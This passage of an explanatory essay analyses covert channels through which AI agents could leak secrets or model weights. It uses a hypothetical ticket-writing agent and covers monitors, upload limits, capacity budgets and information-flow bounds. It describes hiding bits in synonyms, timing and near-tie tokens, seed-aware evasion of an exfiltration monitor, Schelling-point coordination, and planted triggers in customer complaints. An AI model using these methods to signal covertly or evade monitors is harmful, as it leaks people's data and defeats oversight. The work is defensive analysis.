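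An operator still has to decide how many mismatches should raise an alarm. *DiFR* (2025), by several of the same researchers, recommends checking tokens in batches of 5,000 to 10,000, which needs no change to ordinary servers. A batch of 5,000 tokens would hold about 38 ticket summaries, so the company could tell that a batch had a problem but not which ticket caused it.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that combines evidence from many replies. In the paper's tests, honest servers produced mismatches on 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens, depending on the model, and between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one. The monitor gives more weight to mismatches where the two tokens were not close to a tie, because rounding rarely causes those. It raises or lowers a running score after each reply and triggers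 an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance that it will ever raise a false alarm is at most 1%, provided the prompts and servers stay similar to those used to calibrate it.

When Rinberg and colleagues' rule was turned into an alarm that a single dangerous token could trigger, the alarm went off for nearly every honest server. They had left the choice of alarm rule to the operator, so this shows the need for an alarm rule more than a fault in the check.

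The new monitor caught every attacker that did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker that knew the seed could hide its data in near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor took a median of 85 replies to catch such an attacker sending 0.026 bit per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it did not catch one sending 0.030 bit per token within the test's 250 replies.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates may slow the theft of a whole model but do not protect small secrets. At 0.030 bit per token, a 128-bit encryption key takes about 4,200 tokens to leak, or about 15 replies of average length in their tests. The defence does not change the replies, so users lose no quality, but the operator pays for the second server and the extra computing.

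Re-running the model does not detect a covert message if the model itself is the sender. Suppose a planted instruction makes the ticket agent write "broken" when a customer is in debt and "faulty" otherwise. The trusted server runs the model on the same prompt and gets the same word, so the check finds no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Their method also requires a tamper-proof log of every input, output and seed, and assumes that the server being checked has no other channel, such as timing. It therefore can't make up for missing records of what the model read and wrote.

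### What the ticket agent can still send

For the ticket agent, the company has to deal with the wording directly. Choosing one synonym from each pair would remove the 20 bits in the example, but in a real summary the agent would still choose which details to include. To be sure, the release software could ignore the agent's summary and insert a standard text for each category. Every minute, the agent could then send one of eight tickets or stay silent:

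log2(8 + 1) = log2(9) = 3.17 bits a minute, or 0.053 bit per second

This is about a ninth of the original 28.9 bits. The table shows how each restriction changes the capacity when tickets go out only on the minute. The first row assumes that a summary contains 30 letters that each have a look-alike in another alphabet.

| What the release software allows | Bits a minute | What the company loses |
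|---|---|---|
| Any letters, free choice of synonyms, 8 categories | 53.0 | Nothing |
| Standard Latin letters only | 23.0 | The correct spelling of some names |
| One standard summary per category | 3.17 | All details of the fault |
| Two broad categories instead of eight | 1.58 | The means to pick the right specialist |
| A single kind of ticket | 1.00 | Everything except the fact that a customer needs help |

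The first restriction removes more than half of the capacity and barely inconveniences an English-speaking company. The standard summary is more disruptive, because a contractor who receives only "printer fault" has to phone the customer to ask which printer is affected and what happened. The company could avoid some of this by having trusted software copy the customer's complaint into the ticket. The contractor would get the details, and the agent could not influence their wording as long as it could not choose which complaint to attach.

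Before the restrictions, 25.9 of the 28.9 bits were in details that the log does not keep. With fixed release times and standard summaries, those details carry no information, so the log contains every choice the agent can still make.

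## Setting the limit: bits per second, total bits and many agents at once

With fixed release times and standard summaries, the ticket agent can send at most 3.17 bits a minute, or 0.053 bit per second. Under the Orange Book's guideline, the company could ignore a channel that slow. But the agent could send about 4,565 bits a day through it. Whether that is too many depends on what someone could do with them.

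### The Orange Book's three figures

The Orange Book gives its figures in a short section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. A channel above 100 bits per second counts as high-bandwidth because many computer terminals ran at about that rate, and a system should not be called secure if it can leak information as fast as a common device normally outputs it. A channel below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Where possible, administrators should also be able to audit any channel that might carry more than 0.1 bit per second.

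The 1-bit figure was chosen because some slow channels are so deeply built into a system that removing them would be very expensive, and because slowing a channel beyond a certain point also slows the system's legitimate users. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) shows how legitimate users can be slowed. Suppose a secret system acknowledges each message from a less secret one, and the acknowledgements can come only at multiples of *d* seconds. The covert channel can then carry up to 1/*d* bits per second. To keep it to 1 bit per second, the system has to make *d* one second, so it can accept no more than one message a second. At 0.1 bit per second, it could accept only one every ten seconds.

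### Satellite images and encryption keys

Gligor writes that no specific policy justified the values of 1 and 0.1. He argues that an acceptable rate depends on what a system is used for, and gives two examples that lead to very different limits.

One system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits, so a channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about three and a half minutes to leak one. Gligor estimates that the channel could leak up to 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. He considers this threat negligible, partly because an auditor would probably notice a channel used for that long. He would accept 10,000 bits per second or even more for this system.

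The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. At 0.1 bit per second, a key leaks in just under 11 minutes, and the attacker can use it for the rest of the session. For the leak to take the full eight hours, the rate can't exceed 64 bits / 28,800 seconds, or about 0.0022 bit per second. Gligor suggests 0.002, which is one five-millionth of the rate he would accept for the images.

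Both limits may be too generous. An attacker who wants one particular image can get it in minutes. A program that can interpret the images could also estimate the harvest and send that number in a few dozen bits, which would take a few thousandths of a second. AI agents are well suited to this kind of summarizing. An attacker who has received half of the key after four hours has only 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities left to try, which a computer can do quickly. An operator should therefore tolerate a total number of bits well below the length of the secret.

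Gligor also considers who could receive the information. He thinks 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable on a system that holds only Top Secret and Secret data, if nothing can leak below the Secret level. Interference from other programs also makes some channels much harder to use than their capacity suggests. Since developers can't know all this in advance, he recommends delays that security administrators can adjust. An agent's release software would similarly need a separate limit for each destination.

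In his 1999 retrospective, Millen notes that the figure of 100 bits per second was based on teletype terminals, which had become rare. Engineers had since found nearly unavoidable hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second, so 100 no longer seemed high. But the most valuable information on a computer was now probably a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at the supposedly acceptable rate of 1 bit per second. Some experts had also treated the Orange Book's guidelines as binding rules, as Proctor and Neumann did in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992).

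### Short messages and channels that soon close

Capacity describes what a channel can carry in the long run, so a channel with a capacity of zero can still carry a short message. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a channel that gets slower each time someone uses it. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

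n / (2^n − 1)

This approaches zero as *n* grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the channel can carry 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is a minute, 4 bits take 15 minutes, 10 bits take 17 hours and 20 bits take two years. Another of their examples carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, so its capacity is also zero.

The long-run timing leak from the release software that doubles its interval after every missed ticket similarly falls towards zero bits per second. But the limit for the first week is still 173 bits, more than enough for a 128-bit key.

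Gligor calls a channel transient if it carries a fixed amount of information and then disappears. He recommends analysing such a channel if it could leak a lot of data. Operators often start an AI agent for one task and shut it down afterwards, which makes all its channels transient. They may need a stricter rule than Gligor's, because small leaks from many agents add up. If each agent can leak 50 bits before it stops, and the operator starts 100 agents a day, 5,000 bits can leak each day.

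Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. A system's owners use it to specify what they will tolerate, based on a message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and its fidelity, or how accurately it arrives. They can tighten the criterion when the information becomes more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang suggest no values, but the company might decide that the ticket agent must not be able to send the contractor a 20-bit message within a day with 90% accuracy.

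How long a receiver has to listen to a noisy channel depends on how sure it needs to be of the answer. Proctor and Neumann describe a channel that answers a yes-or-no question about every 17 minutes but is wrong a quarter of the time. A receiver that needs to be 99% sure has to collect repeated answers for around five hours. One that needs only 75% confidence, perhaps to bet on a share price, can use the first answer. The channel's capacity is 0.19 bit per answer, or one bit every hour and a half, and the company can't work out either receiver's wait from that figure alone.

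### Removing channels instead of slowing them

Proctor and Neumann think that most secure systems should have no covert channels, and that slowing a channel only postpones the damage. They doubt that many security officers worry about how quickly a secret leaks rather than whether it leaks.

Proctor and Neumann allow some exceptions. A slow channel is tolerable if every secret expires before it could leak. It may also be tolerable if the owners can put a price on their data and an attack would cost more than the data are worth, though they call pricing national security information "foolish and perhaps illegal". Speed does not matter if all users are cleared to see everything. Most channels are harmless if experts have checked every program for hidden code, but nobody can yet check a language model that thoroughly.

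Proctor and Neumann would close the channels that come from shared resources by giving each secrecy level a fixed share, such as a regular slot of processor time, although this wastes any time a level does not use. A less wasteful option is to change the shares only when people log in or out, provided no program can imitate a person doing so. The company could use fixed shares for the tool-call queue that the ticket agent and the web agent both use. If each agent had its own slots, the web agent could no longer tell how busy the ticket agent was.

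Moskowitz and Kang believe that practical systems will always have some covert channels. In one of their examples, an ordinary program sends a secret payroll program a request to calculate an employee's pay from the hours worked, and then resets the hours to zero. It has to wait until the payroll program has read the hours, so the payroll program can signal by varying the wait. The system could close this channel by replying immediately and keeping old copies of the hours for the payroll program to read later. But storage is limited, so the system might delete a copy too soon. The ordinary program would also be unable to detect a lost request. Either failure could leave the employee with the wrong pay, or none.

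The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Proctor and Neumann accept that a practical system apparently can't send messages reliably from a less secret level to a more secret one without a covert channel. They also say that no system can automatically release information in the other direction without creating one. The ticket agent releases information in that direction whenever it reads customer records and writes to the contractor.

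The company could remove that channel by dividing the work so that the agent that writes the tickets never sees the customer records and can't leak them. If the customer's complaint contains enough information for a ticket, I would prefer this to any limit. If the agent needs the records, the company still has to decide how many leaked bits it can tolerate.

### Dividing a limit among many agents

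Suppose the company can tolerate leaking *L* bits of a secret that stays valuable for *T* seconds, and *N* agents know the secret. If each agent can send *R* bits per second, together they can send R × T × N bits before the secret expires. To keep this total within *L*, the limit for each agent has to be

R = L / (T × N)

With one agent and Gligor's eight-hour key, tolerating a leak of 64 bits gives the earlier limit of 0.0022 bit per second. If the company tolerates only 16 bits, so that an attacker would still have to guess the other 48, the limit falls to 0.00056 bit per second. If ten agents know the key, each may send only 0.000056 bit per second.

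The company can allow a higher rate if it shortens the secret's life. Replacing the key every hour instead of every eight hours raises the limit eightfold. But a customer's date of birth never changes, so *T* may be 50 years or more and the permitted rate is practically zero. For secrets like this, the company has to limit the total number of bits.

The capacities of parallel channels add up, so many agents with slow channels can together send data quickly. If a company ran 30,000 agents and each could send 0.1 bit per second, together they could send 3,000 bits per second, or 30 times the rate the Orange Book classed as high. Even the 1,200 or so agents that used the unsanctioned message board could have reached 120 bits per second at the same rate per agent. At that rate, 64 agents could leak a 64-bit key in ten seconds by sending one bit each.

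This sum assumes that the agents cooperate and share a receiver. They must also avoid sending the same bits, for example by agreeing that agent 1 sends the first bit, agent 2 the second, and so on. If each agent had access to only one customer's records, the total could still be 3,000 bits per second, but no customer's data would leak faster than 0.1 bit per second. If the agents' messages went to separate companies that did not share what they learned, each company would receive only part of the total. *N* should therefore be the number of agents that have access to a particular secret and can send messages to the same receiver, or to receivers who work together.

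When *N* is very large, no operator can enforce the limit on each agent separately. For an eight-hour key and 30,000 agents, a tolerance of 64 bits allows each agent about 0.002 bit for the whole session. But an agent that can choose once between two acceptable messages can send a full bit. The operator has to let fewer agents see the key or count the bits from all of them together.

### Capacity budgets and what happens when they renew

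The release software can do this counting with a capacity budget like the one in Metere's monitor, if it deducts every message to a destination from the same balance, whichever agent sent it. Once the balance is too low, the software delays or blocks further messages to that destination from any agent.

Suppose the company sets a budget of 100 bits a week for the contractor. At one release a minute, the ticket agent can send about 32,000 bits a week, or 320 times the budget, so the company has to cut the number of tickets drastically. It might reason that a category carries 3 bits and allow 33 tickets a week, for a total of 99 bits. But the agent could also choose which 33 of the week's 10,080 minutes to use, and that choice can carry about 316 more bits, which brings the total to about 415.

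The company can prevent this by fixing 31 release times in advance, about one every five and a half hours. The software then deducts 3.17 bits at each one, for a total of 98 bits over the week. It does so even if the agent sends nothing, because staying silent is also a choice. But if a customer's printer breaks in the morning, the contractor may not hear about it until the afternoon.

A budget that several agents share can become a covert channel, much like Millen's disk quota. One agent could signal by using up the balance, and another could read the signal when the software delayed its message. The company could instead give each agent a fixed share, but some of the budget would go unused.

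If the budget renews, the total keeps growing, so 100 bits a day allows 36,500 bits in a year and 182,500 in five years. The limit can also fail over short periods. If the balance resets at midnight, an agent can send 100 bits just before and 100 just after, so 200 bits of a key that is valid overnight could leak within minutes. A balance that refills steadily reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An agent that starts with a full balance of 100 bits, refilled at 100 bits a day, can still send 133 bits in eight hours.

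For a secret that lasts for years, the company needs a budget that never renews. It should count everything one receiver could have learned about the secret from any agent, because otherwise replacing an agent would restart the count. If the company decides that the contractor may learn at most 1,000 bits about its customer records, a ticket agent that uses 98 bits a week will exhaust the budget in just over ten weeks. The company then has to stop the tickets, remove the agent's access to the records or accept a larger leak. If the secret is a password or an encryption key, the company can change it and restart the count, because the bits already leaked no longer help anyone.

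## Comparing the limit with what different threats need to send

A thief has to move trillions of bits to copy a language model, but only a single bit to learn whether a particular customer is going bankrupt. A limit that makes the first theft hopeless may delay the second by only a minute.

With fixed release times and standard summaries but no weekly budget, the ticket agent can send 3.17 bits a minute, or about 190 bits an hour. The table shows how long sending various secrets would take at that rate, first for one agent and then for 30,000 agents that know the same secret and report to the same receiver.

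| What the receiver wants | Bits | One agent | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 4.8 million years | 160 years |
| A 100-megabyte customer database | 800 million | 480 years | 6 days |
| 1,000 ten-digit phone numbers | 33,000 | 7 days | 1 minute |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| One yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 minute | 1 minute |

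Together, the 30,000 agents send about 95,000 bits a minute. Every time in the table is at least a minute because the receiver has to wait for the next release.

A tighter limit lengthens all these times but helps little with the smallest secrets. Under the budget of about 98 bits and 31 fixed releases a week, one agent would need 156,000 years to send the database and about nine days to send the key. It could still send the yes-or-no fact at the next release, at most five and a half hours away, and that delay hardly matters if the fact stays true for years.

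### Upload limits for model weights

The ticket agent normally cannot read its own weights, which are stored on the server that runs the model, but someone who has broken into that server can. The server also handles requests from many other users, so the relevant limit is on all the data leaving the data centre. The ticket agent's 190 bits an hour are a tiny part of that.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2024) proposes capping all outgoing data, whether legitimate or not. The cap can protect model weights because they are enormous compared with the text a model writes, whereas most stolen files, such as emails or source code, are small. If the cap is low enough, even an attacker who controls every inference server can't get the weights out over the network.

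Greenblatt illustrated this with a hypothetical future model whose compressed weights take up 100 terabytes. If it wrote a 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10^14 tokens. At 0.1 bit per token, the books would total 8 × 10^13 bits, or 10 terabytes. A thief who managed to use every bit would have a tenth of the model's compressed weights.

To get down to 0.1 bit per token, the developer needs a second, weaker model that it can accept losing. Copies of this model inside and outside the protected data centre both predict the next token, and the data centre sends only what the outside copy needs to correct its predictions. If the weaker model gives the right token a probability of 90%, an efficient code needs log2(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bit to confirm it, and more if the probability is lower.

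Fabien Roger tested this with small open models for the same post. He got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the stronger model to write more predictably. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books could carry 100 terabytes, the size of the weights, so the cap alone would no longer rule out the theft.

Even then, Greenblatt argues, a thief could use only a small part of the traffic. Real users would notice if their answers turned into nonsense, and faking enormous numbers of requests for months would be hard to hide. The developer can also keep a lot of text inside the data centre. Users already have their prompts, so the developer doesn't need to send them back, and rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning can usually stay there too.

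Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to bypass the building's physical security, and about 60% to the weaker claim that restricting and compressing uploads is a useful line of defence. He said he is not a security expert, and he was most uncertain about how many tokens a model generates for each of its parameters. According to a later review on the LessWrong page of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, he has commented that reasoning models made AI models smaller. A smaller model that writes more text would reduce the margin, because an attacker would have less data to steal and the upload limit would have to be higher.

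In its May 2025 report on stronger safeguards, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which limit the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold the model weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of the system would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also found that it had to work out where its data was going to set the limits.

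Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes these controls as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, which is a more modest aim than making theft impossible. Sending out two terabytes of weights would take 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 18 days at 10 megabits per second. The extra time helps defenders only if they have records that would show the theft and someone looks at them. According to the report, the security programme is not meant to withstand nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

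Anthropic's 2025 report also called the controls a step towards completely cutting off the most important systems from outside networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, Anthropic reported in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a prototype of inference verification, a check that limits how much a compromised server can hide in a model's replies.

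### Compression, partial theft and selection

A thief could compress the weights before sending them, which Greenblatt expects would shrink them by some constant factor. If the thief could store each number in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality, one terabyte would become 250 gigabytes. The ticket agent would then need 1.2 million years instead of 4.8 million, and 30,000 agents would need 40 years instead of 160.

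The thief could also train a much smaller model to imitate the original and steal the imitation. If it were a hundredth of the size, 30,000 agents could send it out in about 1.6 years, which is more plausible. But the training would occupy many of the data centre's processors for a long time, and Greenblatt thinks that would be very hard to hide. An upload limit also does little against a thief who controls the servers, because, as Greenblatt points out, the thief could run the model there without monitoring and wouldn't need to move the weights.

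The developer can also hinder someone who copies the weights piece by piece by regularly shuffling the order of the neurons within each layer, which doesn't change the model's answers. Pieces copied before and after a shuffle won't fit together until the thief matches them up, which takes either work inside the data centre or more uploads. A model with half its weights missing is also unlikely to be much use.

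Half a customer database, on the other hand, is worth about half the price of a whole one, and a receiver may want even less. Suppose the company has 100,000 customers and 100 of them are about to go bankrupt. There are about 2^1136 ways to choose 100 customers out of 100,000, so a list of the right ones takes about 1,136 bits. The ticket agent could send that list in six hours, while the whole database would take 480 years. A creditor or a competitor might pay more for the list than for the database.

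Producing this list requires selecting the facts that matter to the receiver. A language model that has read the records can make a good guess at them, but an ordinary compression program can't.

### Schroeder de Witt's strategic confinement argument

This ability to select is the basis of Schroeder de Witt's argument that a limit on bits does not limit harm.

If a simple program leaks whatever it finds in memory and can send only a few bits, those bits will probably be worthless. A strategic agent can search the records for the most damaging fact and use its few bits to send that. Schroeder de Witt gives examples that have yes-or-no answers: whether someone is likely to default on a loan, has a particular diagnosis or belongs to a protected category.

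The receiver also has to know which question the agent is answering, but the two may be able to settle this without sending extra bits. Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out to all of them, now called a Schelling point. Two strangers who have to meet in a city on a certain day, with no way to contact each other, might both go to the main railway station at noon. Similarly, if one question about a customer is obviously the most damaging, the agent and the receiver may both choose it, and the channel has to carry only the answer.

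This could be seen as just good compression, with common knowledge as the codebook, which capacity has always covered by allowing for the best possible code. Schroeder de Witt agrees about the code, but he is concerned that the agent chooses what the compressed message preserves according to the harm it will do.

He overstates the difference between programs and agents, though. The owner of Lampson's billing service could have written it to report only the customer's credit rating. Gligor already set a stricter limit for a system that generated encryption keys than for one that stored crop images, because he assumed a thief would target the keys. With an agent, however, nobody has to know beforehand what the records contain. It can discover a damaging fact that its master would not have thought to ask about.

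According to Schroeder de Witt, a bandwidth limit does support a conclusion about harm if the operator can establish any one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them, where entropy is the receiver's uncertainty about it in bits.

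The company would struggle to establish the first condition for the ticket agent. Even if the agent had no strategy of its own, an attacker could supply one by planting an instruction to use the category "billing" whenever a customer is about to go bankrupt. The company would therefore also have to show that nobody who can influence the agent's instructions is strategic, which is difficult because attackers generally are strategic.

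A planted instruction also defeats the second condition, since it tells the agent which fact to send and how. Without such an instruction, the condition depends on how well the agent and receiver can coordinate, and there is still little evidence about that. Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary work suggesting that independent agents find compatible schemes more reliably when they have shared documents, repeated interaction and common knowledge. The company could make coordination harder by limiting shared documents and repeated interaction. But if the receiver is another copy of the same model, it has the same training and will probably single out the same facts as notable.

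The company can at least calculate whether the third condition holds. A 128-bit key has 128 bits of entropy, so a limit of 20 bits satisfies the condition easily. A yes-or-no fact has at most 1 bit, and a single ticket can carry 3.17 bits, which is enough to reveal it.

Defenders can use capable models too, but Schroeder de Witt argues that better models help them mainly with monitoring and reducing capacity, while helping agents turn whatever capacity is left into harm. Sufficiently capable agents may also coordinate through channels that monitors cannot detect. Defenders have options besides monitoring, such as withholding the customer records so that an agent can't select facts from them, however capable it is.

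### How far a few bits can improve a guess

The idea that harm may not track the number of bits sent is older than AI agents, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, studies how much a program's outputs help someone who wants its secrets. The works he cites from this field include Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) and Alvim and colleagues' *Measuring Information Leakage Using Generalized Gain Functions* (2012).

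Smith compared two programs that both hold a secret, which an attacker will try to guess once. When his example is applied to a random 128-bit key, the first program always reveals 17 of the key's bits. The second reveals the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, which is true of one key in eight, and otherwise reveals only that those bits are not all zero.

The first program leaks 17 bits of mutual information about a 128-bit key. The second reveals the whole key one time in eight, which averages 16 bits, plus about 0.17 for revealing which case applies. By this measure the second program is slightly safer. But after the first program runs, the attacker still has to guess 111 bits, so the chance of getting the whole key right is 2^−111. After the second, it is a little over one in eight. Mutual information averages over all the keys, so a small chance of revealing the whole key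 can look like a modest leak.

Smith therefore measured a leak by how much it raises the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which a channel can raise that chance. It is 17 bits for the first program and about 125 for the second.

For a noiseless channel, min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the receiver might see. The ticket agent has nine possible outcomes each minute, so its min-capacity is 3.17 bits a minute. This is the same as its ordinary capacity, so the company doesn't need to recalculate anything.

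Noise can make the two figures differ. With the random delays of 0 to 59 seconds, an agent could hand over its ticket at second 0 for no and second 30 for yes. The contractor can then read the answer with certainty from half the tickets, which gives a capacity of 0.5 bit. It can guess the rest and be right half the time. Overall it gets the fact right 75% of the time instead of 50%, which is 1.5 times as often, so the min-capacity is log2(1.5) = 0.58 bit. An operator who relies on noise and worries about small facts leaking should calculate the min-capacity.

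Smith's measure covers a receiver who must guess the whole secret correctly in one try. Alvim and colleagues allow for other goals, such as getting close to the right answer, guessing a password within three attempts or making money. They describe each goal with a gain function, which gives the receiver's gain for every combination of action and secret. They show that a channel with a min-capacity of *k* bits can multiply the receiver's expected gain by at most 2^k.

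To see why, suppose the channel can deliver nine different messages. A receiver who never sees the message could pick one of the nine at random and act on it. One time in nine the guess is right, and the receiver does as well as if it had read the message. The receiver's expected gain without the channel is therefore at least a ninth of the gain with it, so the channel can multiply the gain by at most 9, which is 2^3.17.

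Noisy channels need some algebra. Let p(x) be the probability of secret *x*, g(w,x) the gain from action *w* when the secret is *x*, and P(y|x) the probability that the receiver sees message *y* when the secret is *x*. The best expected gains without and with the message are

V0 = max over w of Σx p(x) g(w,x)

V1 = Σy max over w of Σx p(x) P(y|x) g(w,x)

Let m(y) be the largest value of P(y|x) for any secret. If no gain is negative, replacing P(y|x) with m(y) can only make V1 larger. The factor m(y) then comes out of the inner sum, and the rest is V0:

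V1 ≤ V0 × Σy m(y) = 2^k × V0

The bound also covers strategic senders, because the agent's code is part of P(y|x) and the sum cannot exceed 9 for nine possible messages, whatever code the agent uses. Schroeder de Witt objects that in this field the analyst fixes the gain function from outside, whereas strategic agents can choose the fact that has the greatest effect. The result still holds, since it applies to every gain function with no negative values, but the company has to calculate V0 for the most damaging fact in the records rather than an average one.

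The company can also apply the bound to the harm it suffers instead of the receiver's gain. The expected harm with the message is then at most 2^k times the greatest expected harm the receiver could cause without it.

### The conditions on the bound

The requirement that no gain is negative excludes some realistic attacks. Suppose a customer has a 50% chance of going bankrupt this year, and someone at the contractor can bet $100 either way at even odds. Without inside information, the expected gain is zero. With one correct bit from the ticket agent, it is $100. The bound fails here because it says one bit can at most double the expected gain, and twice zero is zero. The company can restore the bound by measuring gains from the worst outcome, a loss of $100. The expected gain then rises from $100 to $200, exactly double.

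A blackmailer or an investor may likewise lose a lot by being wrong. For them, one bit can turn an attack not worth attempting into one that is almost sure to be profitable. This supports Schroeder de Witt's warning, although the bound is still correct once the analyst counts the losses.

V0 also has to include everything the receiver already knows. If the contractor has learned 100 bits of a 128-bit key from somewhere else, its chance of guessing the rest is 2^−28. Another 20 bits from the ticket agent would raise that to 2^−8, or one in 256. For the same reason, *k* has to cover all the messages that can reach the receiver. Min-capacities add up as ordinary capacities do, so ten tickets allow a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

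The bound limits the receiver's expected gain, averaged over possible secrets. It does not guarantee that every customer's loss will be small, and an agent that protects most customers may expose a few completely.

### Large and small secrets under the same bound

When the secret is a number the receiver cannot predict, the bound gives the following chances of guessing it in one try. The ticket agent can send 20 bits in just over six minutes of tickets.

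| Secret | With no message | After one ticket (3.17 bits) | After 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifty-fifty fact | 1 in 2 | Certain | Certain |
| Which one of 100,000 customers is bankrupt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 11,111 | Certain |
| A six-digit access code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 111,111 | Certain |
| A 128-bit key | 2^−128 | 2^−124.8 | 2^−108 |

Twenty bits multiply the chance of guessing the key by about a million, but the chance is still negligible. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try the remaining 2^108 keys. A single bit doubles the chance of guessing the fifty-fifty fact, from one half to certainty.

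Schroeder de Witt expects a limit to work when the harm is spread over many bits of a record and to fail when it depends on one or two facts. The 2^k bound from research on measuring information flow implies the same for these two ends of the table, and it also covers the secrets in between, such as the access code. The company can estimate the receiver's chance of success without the agent, multiply it by 2^k and decide whether the result is acceptable.

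The bound also shows that Schroeder de Witt's third condition is too lenient, because a harmful fact is not necessarily safe when the channel's capacity is below the fact's entropy. In Millen's imaginary machine, where a third user sometimes flips the stored value, the capacity is 0.53 bit per check when that user leaves the value unchanged 90% of the time. This is about half the entropy of a fifty-fifty fact, but a receiver who checks once will still get the fact right nine times out of ten. Elsewhere in his note, Schroeder de Witt asks for a channel that carries "almost no information" about the fact, which is the safer rule.

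A limit can still contain the harm from leaking small facts when that harm grows with the number of people affected. Suppose each of the 100,000 customers has a private yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely and each customer's answer independent of the others. The agent can send about 4,565 bits a day, so it needs about 22 days to reveal all the answers exactly. Under the weekly budget, it could reveal 98 a week. The company can't protect a particular customer the receiver has singled out, but it can prevent a quick leak about everyone. If one answer is rare, as with the bankruptcies, the agent can list only the exceptions, which takes far fewer bits than one per customer.

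### Signals that reach the agent

All of these threats involve information leaving the company, but a covert channel can also carry commands in, as in Gligor's example of an accounts payable program whose hidden code prints unauthorised cheques. The hidden code starts the exchange by sending the user's program an ordinary, permitted message. Only the reply is forbidden, because the system does not let a less trusted program influence a more trusted one.

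One bit is enough to trigger a payment that the two sides arranged beforehand, but a new order needs more. Suppose the company has 1,000 suppliers and cheques can be for any whole number of dollars up to $10,000. Choosing a supplier takes 10 bits and choosing an amount takes 13.3, so a full order takes about 23 bits, or eight messages at 3.17 bits each.

Slowing the channel would not reduce the size of the cheque, so the company has to restrict what the program may do, for example by capping its daily payments or requiring a person to approve new suppliers.

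The ticket agent could receive such a signal if the contractor marked each finished ticket "resolved" or "unresolved", which would send back one bit per ticket. A customer's complaint might contain a hidden instruction to behave normally until three tickets in a row come back unresolved, and then to start leaking. The company could test the agent for weeks and see nothing wrong.

Replies also let the contractor choose which secrets the agent sends. Over 17 tickets, the contractor could send back 17 bits, enough to pick out any one of the 100,000 customers. The agent could then answer a prearranged question about that customer in its next ticket. The two would no longer need to find the same fact striking, as they do in Schroeder de Witt's argument.

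The company could cut off this channel by hiding the replies from the agent and showing them only to its staff. That would work for the status field but not for the complaints, which the agent has to read to write tickets. A complaint of a few hundred words contains thousands of bits, and an attacker can put an instruction there in plain English. If an agent reads text from outsiders, a limit on covert inward signals therefore protects very little unless the company also restricts what the agent can do.

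## Testing the limit and deciding whether to accept the gap

The ticket agent's limit of 3.17 bits a minute assumes that the release software works as designed. If long summaries still delayed some tickets by a few milliseconds, the agent could signal through the length of its summaries, even though nobody will read them, and the calculation would not include this channel.

The Orange Book required developers to test for faults like this. From class B2 upwards, their test documents had to report how well their countermeasures reduced covert channel bandwidth. Gligor distinguishes these tests from the earlier estimates, which give an upper bound before anyone installs a countermeasure and which engineers may work out on paper. A test always involves measuring what still gets through once the countermeasures are in place. It can also confirm that a suspected channel is real and that the log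 captures what it should.

Gligor asks that methods for finding channels be repeatable, so that independent evaluators working from the same material get the same results. A bandwidth test should meet the same standard. The company would have to record the software version and settings, the test data, and the expected and actual results. Metere draws his random test data from a seeded generator so that someone else can reproduce it. Tailor fixes the attack settings and pass marks before each run and keeps a record of the best attacks.

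### Sending random bits through the defence

A test encoder is a program that does what a leaking agent would do. For each channel, Metere writes an encoder that hides random bits in an ordinary message, and a decoder that knows the scheme. The message goes through the whole defence, and the decoder tries to read the bits from whatever comes out. If the defence has blocked the message, the decoder gets an empty text. After many trials, the tester has a long list of pairs, each made up of a bit X that the encoder sent and a bit Y that the decoder reported. The tester then estimates the mutual information from how often each combination occurs:

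I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log2[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

To look for the late tickets, the company could send 0 by giving the release software a one-line summary and 1 by giving it a 10,000-word summary. The decoder reports 1 whenever a ticket arrives later than usual. Suppose 400 tickets give these counts:

| Bit sent | Decoder reports 0 | Decoder reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 |

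Each correct combination makes up 0.3 of the total and each wrong one 0.2. If the channel were closed, all four would be about 0.25. The mutual information is

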